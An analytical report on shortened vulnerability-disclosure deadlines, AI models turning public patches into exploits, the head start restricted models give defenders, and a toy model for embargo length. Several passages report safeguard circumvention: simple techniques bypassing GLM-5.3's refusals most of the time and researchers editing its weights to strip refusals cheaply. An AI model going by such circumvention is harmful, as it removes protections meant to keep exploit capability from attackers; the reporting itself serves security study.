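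| Vendor releases the patch on | Details under 90 + 30 | Full 90 | Full 60 | Full 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 50 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 80 | Day 110 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| No patch by the deadline | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |

Until February, the change mostly affects slow vendors. If a vendor patches a flaw within 60 days, Project Zero will publish later than it used to, unless the vendor asks it to publish sooner. The 30-day limit is much harsher, because if a vendor needs 80 days, its flaw will be public for 50 days before the patch arrives.

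For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will cut its 90-day disclosure limit to 30 days for those of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest. The limit will remain seven days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Anthropic will also wait 30 days after a patch, down from 45, before it shares full technical details, and will bring in an outside coordinator if a maintainer hasn't answered within 15 days, down from 30.

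Anthropic had not been strictly enforcing its old 90-day limit. It is still withholding details of serious flaws that it reported more than 90 days ago, and it has now given their maintainers another 30 days. Zorz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that those flaws have already passed a deadline three times as long as the new one. The published length of an embargo may therefore be a poor guide to how long the finder actually waits.

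Anthropic and Project Zero gave similar reasons. Anthropic said that a 90-day wait made sense when a flaw could stay private for months, but that it was seeing more flaws rediscovered as models improved. Models can also help write the repairs. A single date is easy to automate, and Silvanovich said Project Zero no longer has time to negotiate with vendors over whether each flaw counts as fixed, now that it finds several a week in software where it once found a few a year.

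Neither published a new rediscovery rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the cut the evidence justifies. If the chance of rediscovery were now 20% per month, someone else would find a flaw about 49% of the time during a 90-day embargo and 20% of the time during a 30-day one. At the 2017 average rates, the same cut would have lowered the risk by only a few percentage points.

Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether to withhold a flaw's details after a patch comes out. Silvanovich thinks the old 30-day wait has become meaningless, because attackers can work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately, and that it gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic is keeping a 30-day wait. This could still protect people from attackers who lack a good model or the patience to use one, but it also delays details that might help defenders detect an attack.

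They also treat severity differently. Anthropic sets a shorter deadline for worse flaws, while Project Zero ignores severity when setting deadlines because it affects how much a flaw harms users but not whether attackers find it. A severe flaw does more damage if attackers find it during the embargo, but also if the researcher publishes before there is a patch, so severity alone is not a reason to publish sooner. Anthropic did not explain its two deadlines, but they could help an overworked maintainer decide what to repair first. The difference between the policies is smaller in practice because Project Zero reports only flaws of substantial severity.

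Anthropic and Project Zero both make exceptions for slow repairs. Anthropic will agree a separate timetable for critical infrastructure and for flaws in technical standards that many programs share. Project Zero has removed most of its special cases but still occasionally grants extra time for hardware, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors. Anthropic's new limits also do not cover flaws that AI has found and no person has reviewed. Zorz noted that the company did not say which deadline applies to those.

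### The vendors' objections

Before changing its rule, Project Zero consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports. They worried most that if the deadline were suddenly shortened, flaws would be published before they had fixed them, and attackers could use those flaws while vendors were still learning to work faster. They also feared that engineers would rush to fix the flaws Project Zero reported and put off worse ones reported by other researchers. Some vendors might decide they could never meet the deadline and stop trying.

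The worry about priorities is hard to answer, because a vendor with a critical flaw that a customer reported quietly and a lesser one with a public deadline in three weeks will probably fix the lesser one first. Project Zero responded to the vendors by phasing in the cut over more than a year. Anthropic gave about six weeks' notice, but it promises to include a patch or other protection with its reports where possible, and to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it a large batch.

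For small projects, even a good report leaves most of the work undone, because writing a security patch that breaks nothing else takes more work than finding the flaw. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026), who maintains software for the programming language OCaml, complained that AI had greatly increased the number of reports while maintainers could check and repair flaws no faster than before. A shorter deadline can make a large company hire more engineers, but a volunteer may have no more time to spend on repairs.

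### The patch-gap experiment

In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested how well an attacker could use fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, adds security fixes to its public source code before it releases them to users. It describes them there as ordinary improvements, according to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026).

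Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, simple tools, the current version of Firefox, and only the information that was public when that version came out. The model had to recognise the security fixes and build a working attack without further help. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The attacks required only that the victim visit a web page. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed 48 hours per attempt, and the fastest took 12.

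The $1,000 is the cost of one more attack after a lot of preparation. The researchers spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, or about $17,000 for each version they broke. That total includes preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A criminal might need less preparation, or could spread the cost over many more targets, but someone starting from nothing is unlikely to succeed for $1,000.

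Besides the public repairs, attacks on the newest versions also needed a flaw that nobody had published, which GLM 5.3 found again in every attempt, Cornelißen reports. So the experiment partly measured the model's ability to find new flaws. Keeping the repairs private would have removed one part of these attacks, but anyone who ran the same model could still have found the unpublished flaw. This result does not establish a rediscovery rate of 100% among independent searchers, because every attempt used the same model and instructions. The researchers reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October.

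The researchers spent roughly another $100,000 on similar attacks on Chrome, without success. They don't think this is strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. But it does mean we can't assume that an attacker could exploit every patch with $1,000 and a weekend of work.

No provider's safeguards stopped the experiment, although the researchers presented it to the model as a security exercise. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) also found the model's safeguards weak. Simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The Anthropic researchers judged the model about as capable of building attacks as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about five months earlier and restricted to trusted defenders through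 Project Glasswing.

For software like Firefox, the experiment supports Project Zero's view of the wait after a patch. If an attacker can reconstruct a flaw for $1,000 in a day or two, withholding the technical write-up adds little more than that expense and delay. Getting the patch to users sooner would protect them more. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, which could still leave an attacker several days. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and not releasing fixes at the same time for flaws that an attacker could combine. Cornelißen adds that they are most worried about devices such as routers and phones, because updates for these can take weeks or months. Closed software isn't necessarily much safer, since Anthropic has shown that Mythos can identify fixes by analyzing compiled Windows programs.

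### When a rumour is enough

An embargo hides the details of a flaw, but an attacker with a good AI model may need only a hint. In August 2026, Madhavapeddy received a private report about a flaw in an OCaml web library. Given a rough idea of what to look for, Madhavapeddy's AI agent found several related flaws and built a working attack on a local test server in under a minute. Madhavapeddy then posted a repair publicly so colleagues could check it, and about ten minutes later Madhavapeddy's own website began receiving probes that matched the flaw.

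This is one maintainer's experience, and neither part of it is conclusive. The agent was looking at the right code, which someone who had heard only a vague rumour might have to find first. The probes may also have been unrelated to the repair, since automated scanners constantly try common attacks on websites.

In an older experiment that Madhavapeddy cites, an agent based on GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 known flaws (87%) when the researchers gave it the public description of each, and one (7%) when they didn't. A public description contains more than a rumour does, but today's models also need less help than GPT-4 did.

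Madhavapeddy also quotes an industry figure for the average time between a patch and the first attack, which fell from about 63 days in 2018–19 to minus seven now. Attacks therefore start, on average, a week before the patch. This average probably exaggerates the danger of a typical flaw, because it covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and a few that they used secretly for months before a patch can lower it a lot.

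Bruce Schneier, one of the researchers behind the 2017 rediscovery study, drew wider attention to Madhavapeddy's account in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026). He also quoted the programmer Simon Willison, who thought such speeds looked incompatible with the way open-source projects use embargoes. To fix a flaw, a project has to tell some people about it. Each reviewer, distributor or large customer who gets an early warning could accidentally reveal something, and a careless question on a mailing list might now be enough to start an attacker's search.

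### An embargo that broke

In October 2026 PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, faced most of these problems in one week. A security audit had found one of the two critical flaws in 2024. PHP's engineers disagreed about how to fix it, because the options might break existing websites or require changes to many other people's software. No one knew how to turn the flaw into a serious attack, and work on a fix stalled repeatedly, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026).

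Then two security companies, Calif and Wiz, each found both flaws with the help of AI and built working attacks. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) reports that they used models from different developers. The case is a good example of the rediscovery that Anthropic and Project Zero describe, though both companies were looking for flaws in some of the most widely used software, where searchers are likely to overlap.

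PHP planned to release the patches on 22 October but brought the date forward by a day after word got out. The PHP Foundation blamed Calif for a leaked video of the attack and another company, Chainguard, for publishing fixes about six hours early, Silcock writes. In *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the Foundation urged everyone who ran PHP to update immediately. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline while they updated.

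Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The leaks that Silcock describes seem to have happened within about 17 hours, so the attempt probably came before them. If so, either someone else had found the flaws or word of them had leaked earlier. Even so, Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026) reported that the mass hacking of websites that many people feared was largely averted.

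Both sides of the argument about deadlines can use this case. PHP released the patches between seven and twelve weeks after the AI-assisted review caused alarm in August. A strict 30-day deadline would have passed long before the patches were ready, and publishing the flaws then would have exposed much of the web. Waiting 90 days would also have been dangerous, because an attacker may have had the flaws by mid-October. A firm deadline might have helped most in 2024, when the engineers knew about one of the flaws and had little reason to hurry.

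### Findings that nobody can patch

AI researchers have often borrowed their ideas about disclosure from computer security. OpenAI called its gradual release of GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using a term from that field. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two students who built and published their own version of GPT-2, also compared the release to computer security, but he objected that embargoes on software flaws often lasted only about a month, while OpenAI was waiting several months.

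Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then both at Oxford, argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that the comparison was misleading. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers because attackers might well find the flaw anyway, while programmers can usually write a patch within weeks that removes it completely and can be sent to users over the internet. Without a patch, much of the argument for publishing disappears. In 2003, for example, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master-key locks.

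Shevlane and Dafoe think many misuses of AI are more like the master key, because they exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and no software update will change that. Automatic detection might help, but it could require monitoring private calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They did not consider the other benefits of open science, which could still make publishing the better choice.

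Hall and colleagues take a more favourable view of the security tradition. They point out that a weakness exists whether or not anyone publishes it, and that publication teaches other designers what to avoid. They also favour disclosing in stages over telling everyone at once. Their argument works well for an AI company's safeguards, which the company can redesign, but badly for a toxin, because no one can redesign the human body.

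The evidence from 2026 partly supports Shevlane and Dafoe, but it weakens their distinction between software and AI. Software patches still work, but attackers can now read them before many users have installed them. A published flaw in a router that gets updates twice a year may be almost as hard to fix as a bad physical lock. Some AI misuse, by contrast, has become easier to block than ordinary software flaws are to patch. Anthropic added its new classifier to Fable 5 without users having to install anything, though Z.ai cannot do the same with GLM 5.3.

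AI also changes who benefits from a publication. Shevlane and Dafoe thought publication most helped people who were skilled enough to use a finding but couldn't have discovered it themselves. An agent like the one in Epoch's experiment lets less skilled people use a published flaw, so publication could help more attackers than before. But the same agent may also let them discover the flaw without the publication, so withholding it would achieve less. Project Zero and Anthropic are betting that the second effect is now larger for software.

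Nobody has shown that the same is true of dangerous findings in chemistry or biology, where a computer can't check a guess in seconds and a failed experiment may take weeks. The 30-day limit is also meant to hurry someone into writing a patch. If a laboratory applied it to a finding with no patch to write, disclosure on day 30 would only teach more people how to do harm.

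## Using a temporary lead to prepare defences

An installed patch keeps protecting people after rivals have caught up with whoever found the flaw. Suppose a company is five months ahead in building AI models that find software flaws. If everyone patches a flaw in month 3, it will still be fixed in year 5, long after the company has lost its lead. A lead of a few months can therefore reduce a risk that would otherwise last for years, if defenders use those months well.

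### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, called this interval an *adaptation buffer* in a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The buffer runs roughly from when the leading developers reach a dangerous capability until that capability is widely available. Toner thought that stopping such capabilities from spreading would be unrealistic and would take heavy-handed controls, and that governments should therefore use the buffer to prepare. Under the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) definition, the buffer can start earlier, when defenders first anticipate the capability.

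*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, explains why to expect such a buffer. As chips and algorithms improve, a given capability costs less to build, so more people can afford it. The same improvements let the richest developers build better models for the same money. Those developers will therefore usually encounter new dangers first and can warn others.

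Suppose training a model with a dangerous capability costs $100 million, and the cost halves every eight months. A group with $1 million would have to wait almost four and a half years to train its own. But if another developer trains such a model after five months and posts the weights, the group only has to pay to run it. Open-weight models can therefore end a buffer years before most attackers could afford the training.

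### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. Participants included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anthropic offered $100 million worth of free use and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. It wanted these organisations to find and patch flaws in their own code before this model, or another like it, became widely available. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explained that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks and chain them together.

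Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It planned to withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments, and open-source maintainers could have a GLM model scan their code. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* also lists access at launch through a subscription and a paid API, so the hold apparently applied only to the weights. Z.ai released the weights around the end of August, a little under five months after Anthropic's announcement.

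Two weeks is enough to fix a few urgent flaws, but it is about half the length of even a shortened 30-day disclosure deadline. Any controls Z.ai added did not last long either. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Anthropic's researchers edited the weights to remove the model's refusals for about $4,400. On one standard test, refusals fell from more than 90% to about 3%, with almost no loss of ability. Other developers had published edited versions within days of the release, so an attacker didn't need to pay for the editing.

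GLM-5.3 also improved suddenly. Z.ai made it by training GLM-5.2 further, and its score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4% to 54.4% in about two months. ExploitBench tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. In July, only about a month before GLM-5.3, the American and British testing institutes had found that Kimi K3, another leading open-weight model, never achieved the most serious kind of attack on any of the benchmark's 41 tasks.

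The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. It called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and put it about four months behind the American frontier, Blanco reports. In Anthropic's assessment, published on 29 September, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. With less than an hour of an expert's attention over one day, it also found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

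These results suggest that Glasswing's advantage in building exploits was nearly over. But the defenders may by then have had better tools than Mythos Preview. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, while Mythos 5, Anthropic's newer model, scored 78.0%. Mythos 5 also benefited more from extra hours in a timed test, completing 181 attack-development tasks in two hours and 247 in six, while GLM-5.3 completed 105 and 130.

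### Found, fixed and installed

Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That number measures progress in finding flaws, and each flaw stays dangerous until users install a patch.

Suppose there are 10,000 flaws. Defenders need a month to find and report the first ones, maintainers then repair 1,000 a month, and users take another month to install each patch. With an eight-month lead, maintainers have six months to make repairs that users can install before attackers get a similar model, which protects people from 6,000 flaws. If the lead shrinks to five and a half months, the number falls to 3,500. The lead is 31% shorter but covers 42% fewer flaws, because reporting and installation take as long as before, and a two-week lead would protect nobody.

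Faster repair can make up for a shorter lead. If maintainers repaired 2,000 flaws a month, the five-and-a-half-month lead would protect people from 7,000 flaws, more than the eight-month lead did at the old repair rate. Money for maintainers might therefore have been more useful than another month of secrecy. But Glasswing's published budget included 25 times as much in model credits as in donations to open-source groups, although members could also use the model to help write patches.

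Some evidence suggests that members' discoveries were reaching the public record. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. Part of the rise could have come from spending much more on searching, since earlier models were already good at finding flaws. The record also doesn't include how many users had installed the fixes.

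Mythos Preview may have helped maintainers most by wasting less of their time. Epoch AI found that it produced fewer false alarms than earlier models and was better at judging which flaws were serious. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. By contrast, the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked code library, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Other AI tools had already examined curl, so there may have been little left to find.

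Z.ai reported 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). SC Media describes 1,097 of them as medium to high severity, whereas Axios describes over 1,000 as high or critical. Four months of Glasswing had evidently left many flaws to find, although Z.ai may have searched different projects.

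Comparing the two lists would test the head start better than counting the flaws on either one. If GLM-5.3 found far fewer serious flaws in software that Glasswing's members had checked than in similar software they hadn't, the five months probably helped a lot. If it found just as many, the members may have removed thousands of flaws without making it much harder to find more.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

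Anyone planning to use a lead needs to know how long it will last. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight models with the closed models released before them. It estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025.

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or taking a program apart to see how it works. A technical person with little security knowledge could usually do the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 would need an expert with ten or more years' experience. Each model got five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best models from February.

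AISI also measured how far models could get through a whole attack on simulated networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. AISI treated this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it had fewer networks to test on. A model might also have stalled because it couldn't keep a long plan going, rather than because it lacked a particular hacking skill.

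CAISI reached a similar answer using different tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's cyber abilities close to those of Opus 4.6 from February. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's index, which combines about fifteen benchmarks. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain that this score falls between those of GPT-5.4 from March and GPT-5.5 from April, which puts GLM-5.3 6 to 7 months behind. They warn that some models' scores come from only a few tests.

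| Measurement | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, combined tests | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, Epoch's index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Between GPT-5.4 (March) and GPT-5.5 (April) | 6 to 7 months |

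Much of the difference between Epoch's figure and the four-month estimates comes from their end dates. AISI counted from the closed model's release to the open model's release. Epoch counted back from October, when GLM-5.3 was about two months old. Counting back from GLM-5.3's announcement in August would make Epoch's gap four or five months, close to CAISI's estimate for the same model. AISI's method is more useful for estimating how long a lead lasts, and Epoch's for estimating how far ahead defenders with the best closed models are today.

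The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. GLM-5.2's lag was almost three months longer on the simulated network than on the short tasks, so attackers may get help with separate steps well before they can hand over a whole operation. An earlier American evaluation put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind, while AISI's short tasks put it only five months behind. *How far behind are open models?* also points out that the first model to pass a given score is likely to have been a little lucky. If testers run more closed models than open ones, closed models get more chances to be lucky, which would exaggerate the lag.

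AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real attack would be harder. But AISI did not tune its methods to get the most out of the open-weight models, so they could probably do somewhat better. AISI also cautioned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would match the jump that Mythos Preview had made in April. Within a few months, GLM-5.3 came close to matching that jump on exploits.

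Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag in general ability of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, so the general gap grew slightly while the cyber gap AISI reported narrowed. A defender who relied on general benchmarks could have wrongly expected the cyber gap to grow.

Open-weight models were also much cheaper to use than the closed models by the time they caught up. AISI calculated that, on tasks both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, about one forty-fifth as much. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. Actual costs could differ, because these figures use the developers' advertised prices and AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers. An attacker with a fixed budget could still try many more targets with an open-weight model than an early user of the closed model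 could, which makes the end of a lead more dangerous than the beginning.

### Did restricted access leave defenders unarmed?

Most defenders, including hospitals and small companies, were not members of Glasswing and had to protect themselves without Mythos, while anyone could download GLM-5.2 from June. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe thought this was backwards. Attackers who use a closed model risk exposing their plans, because the company keeps records and looks for misuse, but they can run an open-weight model privately on eight high-end chips. Saxe wanted far more defenders and security vendors to have the best closed models, even if some attackers also gained access.

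The restrictions also made the defenders' tool less dependable. SecureWorld's *Alert* points out that Anthropic or a US regulator can switch Mythos off, as happened in June, whereas nobody can recall GLM-5.2. Axios reports that when Hugging Face investigated a breach involving OpenAI's models, safeguards on the leading American models blocked its requests for help, so it used GLM-5.2.

But many defenders benefit from repairs made by others. If the Linux Foundation finds and repairs a flaw in widely used software, a hospital can install the patch without having access to Mythos. This helps much less with the hospital's own badly configured network, which no Glasswing member was going to inspect. Giving access first to the people who maintain shared software, then widening it every few weeks, would have answered much of Saxe's objection, though each new group would also have made a leak or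 misuse more likely.

Some defenders could manage without Mythos. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that researchers could already find many of the same bugs by other means, and that the security company Aisle said its own system had beaten Mythos in several tests. The restriction therefore harms outsiders less, but the lead is also less valuable, because attackers could have used other means too.

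### Where were the attacks?

In early October, more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He thought even an accidental release of Mythos in April would have left the world "more or less fine", with more security incidents but no sudden change in the kind of danger. If he was right, Glasswing's head start was worth less than Anthropic believed.

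The lack of known attacks is weaker evidence than it looks. Investigators can often see the malicious code but can't tell which model wrote it, and only closed models leave records with their developers. Blanco relays Lambert's observation that public reports mostly concern closed models, but for these reasons we would expect that even if many attackers preferred open ones. Attackers also need time to turn a new tool into an operation. If Glasswing's patches prevented attacks, those attacks would be missing from the record too.

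Lambert also made the good point, which does not depend on counting attacks, that finding an exploit is only one part of a crime. Someone with a working attack on Firefox, for example, still has to get victims to visit the right web page and then use whatever the attack steals. AI may be able to help with those steps, but improvement on ExploitBench doesn't show that it can.

The evidence became more worrying when a wave of critical flaws, including those in PHP and the software-development platform GitLab, led people to speak of "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, dated 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier argument but admitted he was nervous about it. He thought "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent change in how people maintain software. He also mentioned reports of strained incident responders and a suspected theft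 of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but noted that cryptocurrency companies had a long history of being hacked.

None of this establishes that GLM-5.3 was responsible. Closed models had also improved, and the two companies that found the PHP flaws used models from different developers. Many of October's disclosures came from people trying to get flaws fixed, so a rise in disclosures can mean that defenders are working faster. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 complex simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. That is enough to take the danger seriously, but a model that occasionally succeeds in a simulation may still be a poor tool for most criminals.

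### What makes a head start useful

Defenders can use a lead only if they know what to prepare for. Anthropic's April announcement warned everyone, including organisations outside Glasswing. But competitors also learned from it that a model could do this kind of work, much as Google learned from GPT-3 that bigger models were worth the money. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities. It might well have done so anyway, but the announcement could have shortened the lead it was meant to help defenders use. Telling only the maintainers would have carried less of that risk but left everyone else unprepared.

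A temporary lead also helps only if defenders have something to repair. A software company can use five months to rewrite vulnerable code, but five months would do little about cloned voices, because people would have to change their habits.

Finally, defenders have to finish before the capability spreads. If a defence takes a year and open-weight models catch up in six months, the lead covers only half the work. Defenders would have to start before the leading developers had the capability, or find a way to keep the remaining details secret. An article in Lawfare, a website about law and national security, argued for the broader remedy of making government and private systems harder to attack, and described keeping dangerous models away from bad actors as impossible. Defenders can begin hardening systems without knowing which flaw a future model will find.

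The weaknesses in internet cryptography will again test whether a temporary lead gives defenders enough time. Defenders know about the threat and have replacement standards, so the main uncertainty is how quickly they can adopt the standards. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), prompted by the cryptography announcements, found on 3 December that the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on general ability. If an open-weight model took another 93 days to match the companies' unreleased models, it would do so in early March 2027. The lag AISI found in cyber ability would put the date between April and July. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, and many other organisations will presumably take longer.

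Those dates could easily be too early. Both lags start when a company releases a closed model, and these models are still unreleased, so rivals may take longer to catch up. An open-weight model with a similar general score might also fail to find the same mathematics, or its users might lack the computing power for an attack. But a bank that plans to replace its cryptography in 2029 is relying on one of those obstacles to last for years.

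## Calculating how long to wait

Keeping a finding secret for another month is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it causes. The simple model below uses that comparison to calculate how long an embargo should last. It shows which estimates matter most, and why some embargoes should last a few months while others should last for years or never begin. All its numbers are invented, so its results can't be used to decide how long to withhold a real finding.

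The model uses four quantities, which can change from month to month:

- *S* is the chance that no rival or attacker has the finding yet.
- *h* is the harm per month that publication would add if none of them has it.
- *d* is the harm per month that publication would prevent, by warning defenders, if one of them does have it.
- *b* is the other benefit of publication per month, such as letting scientists check and use the result.

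The gain from waiting one more month is then

S × h − (1 − S) × d − b

and the value of a whole embargo is the sum of these monthly gains. Waiting is worthwhile in any month when *S* is above (d + b) / (h + d). Independent discovery and the possibility of a defence, which *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* treats as central to whether publication helps attackers or defenders, enter the formula through *S* and *d*.

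For the training recipe and the software flaw below, someone else finds the result at a constant rate λ, so S = e^(−λt) after *t* months, as in the earlier model of lead times.

### A training insight

Suppose that publishing the recipe for cheaper training would each month do 10 units of harm by helping rivals and 2 units of good. Nobody needs a warning about it, so *d* is zero. The laboratory should wait as long as *S* is above 0.2. The wait is about 8 months if λ is 0.2 and about 4 months if λ is 0.4.

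With λ at 0.2, the 8-month embargo is worth about 24 units. A longer one is worth less, because by then the laboratory is mostly keeping the recipe from people who would use it harmlessly. After about 25 months these losses outweigh the earlier gains, so the laboratory would have done better to publish on the first day.

The speed of rediscovery matters more than the size of the harm. If publication did twice as much harm, the laboratory should wait about three and a half months longer, whereas doubling the rediscovery rate λ halves the embargo. A laboratory that misjudges λ by a factor of two still gets most of the available value. It loses about a third of that value if it waits 8 months when it should have waited 4, and 18% if it waits 4 months when it should have waited 8.

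The risk of leaks shortens the best embargo in the same way as the risk of rediscovery. If employees have a 10% chance per month of leaking the recipe, λ rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and the best embargo falls to 5.4 months. Once a rival has published the recipe, *S* is zero and every further month of silence loses 2 units. A training recipe has no flaw to fix, but a better recipe can make it obsolete. If obsolescence halves *h* every eight months and *b* stays the same, the laboratory should publish after 5.6 months instead of 8.

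The calculated wait is more sensitive to the assumption that publication does no harm once a single rival has the recipe. Publishing at parity can still help slower developers, as the example of the ten followers showed. If that help did 1 unit of harm a month, the embargo should last 11 months. If it did more than 2 units a month, the benefits would never outweigh the harm, and a laboratory worried about slower developers would have no reason to publish.

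### A flaw that a vendor can repair

Suppose a researcher has reported a serious software flaw to the vendor, which hasn't fixed it yet. If the researcher publishes, attacks will do 20 units of harm a month. If the researcher keeps quiet and an attacker already knows about the flaw, secret attacks will do 50 units a month, because nobody will know to switch off the vulnerable feature or look for intruders. So *h* is 20 and *d* is 30. Let *b* be 1.

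The researcher should wait only while *S* is above 0.62. *S* falls to that level after 9.6 months if λ is 0.05, and after 1.6 months, or about 48 days, if λ is 0.3. The researcher should therefore publish once there is a 38% chance that an attacker knows about the flaw, whereas the laboratory with the recipe should wait until there is an 80% chance that a rival has the recipe.

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, derived essentially the same rule by comparing the expected cost of disclosing a flaw with that of keeping quiet. Disclosing a flaw reduces the expected cost of attacks only if

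p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

Here *p* is the chance that an attacker would otherwise find the flaw. C_priv is the cost of attacks while only a few attackers know about the flaw, and C_pub is the cost of attacks after disclosure. These correspond to 1 − S, *d* and *h* respectively, with *b* left out. In the example, *p* would have to be above 40%.

Rescorla then estimated *p* from data on how quickly people find flaws, and doubted that it was usually high enough, even after assuming that everyone who rediscovers a flaw is an attacker. The chance that someone rediscovers a flaw can't be higher than the share of flaws that people ever find. If a program has 1,000 flaws and people find 50 of them during its life, that chance is at most 5%. Rescorla could not rule out from the data that there are so many flaws that finding some barely reduces the number left. He was writing long before AI models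 could search for flaws, and a tool that found 500 of the 1,000 would raise the limit to 50%.

A researcher who is unsure about λ should lean towards a short embargo. The table shows what three embargoes are worth at each rate.

| Length of embargo | Value if λ is 0.05 | Value if λ is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 months | 27 | 14 |
| 3.2 months | 48 | 4 |
| 9.6 months | 84 | −139 |

Waiting 9.6 months is best if rediscovery is slow but very bad if it is fast. If both rates are equally likely, the best wait is 3.2 months. This is close to the old 90-day deadline only by coincidence, because the numbers used here are invented and different ones would give a different wait.

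Sharing the secret also shortens the best embargo. If the researcher warns ten companies, and each has a 1% chance per month of leaking the flaw, λ rises from 0.05 to 0.15 and the best embargo falls from 9.6 months to 3.2. If attackers are already using the flaw, *S* is zero and each month of silence adds 31 units of harm. Silvanovich kept exceptions for such cases in Project Zero's new policy. Project Zero may publish details that others have already made public, and it handles flaws under attack according to a separate Google policy.

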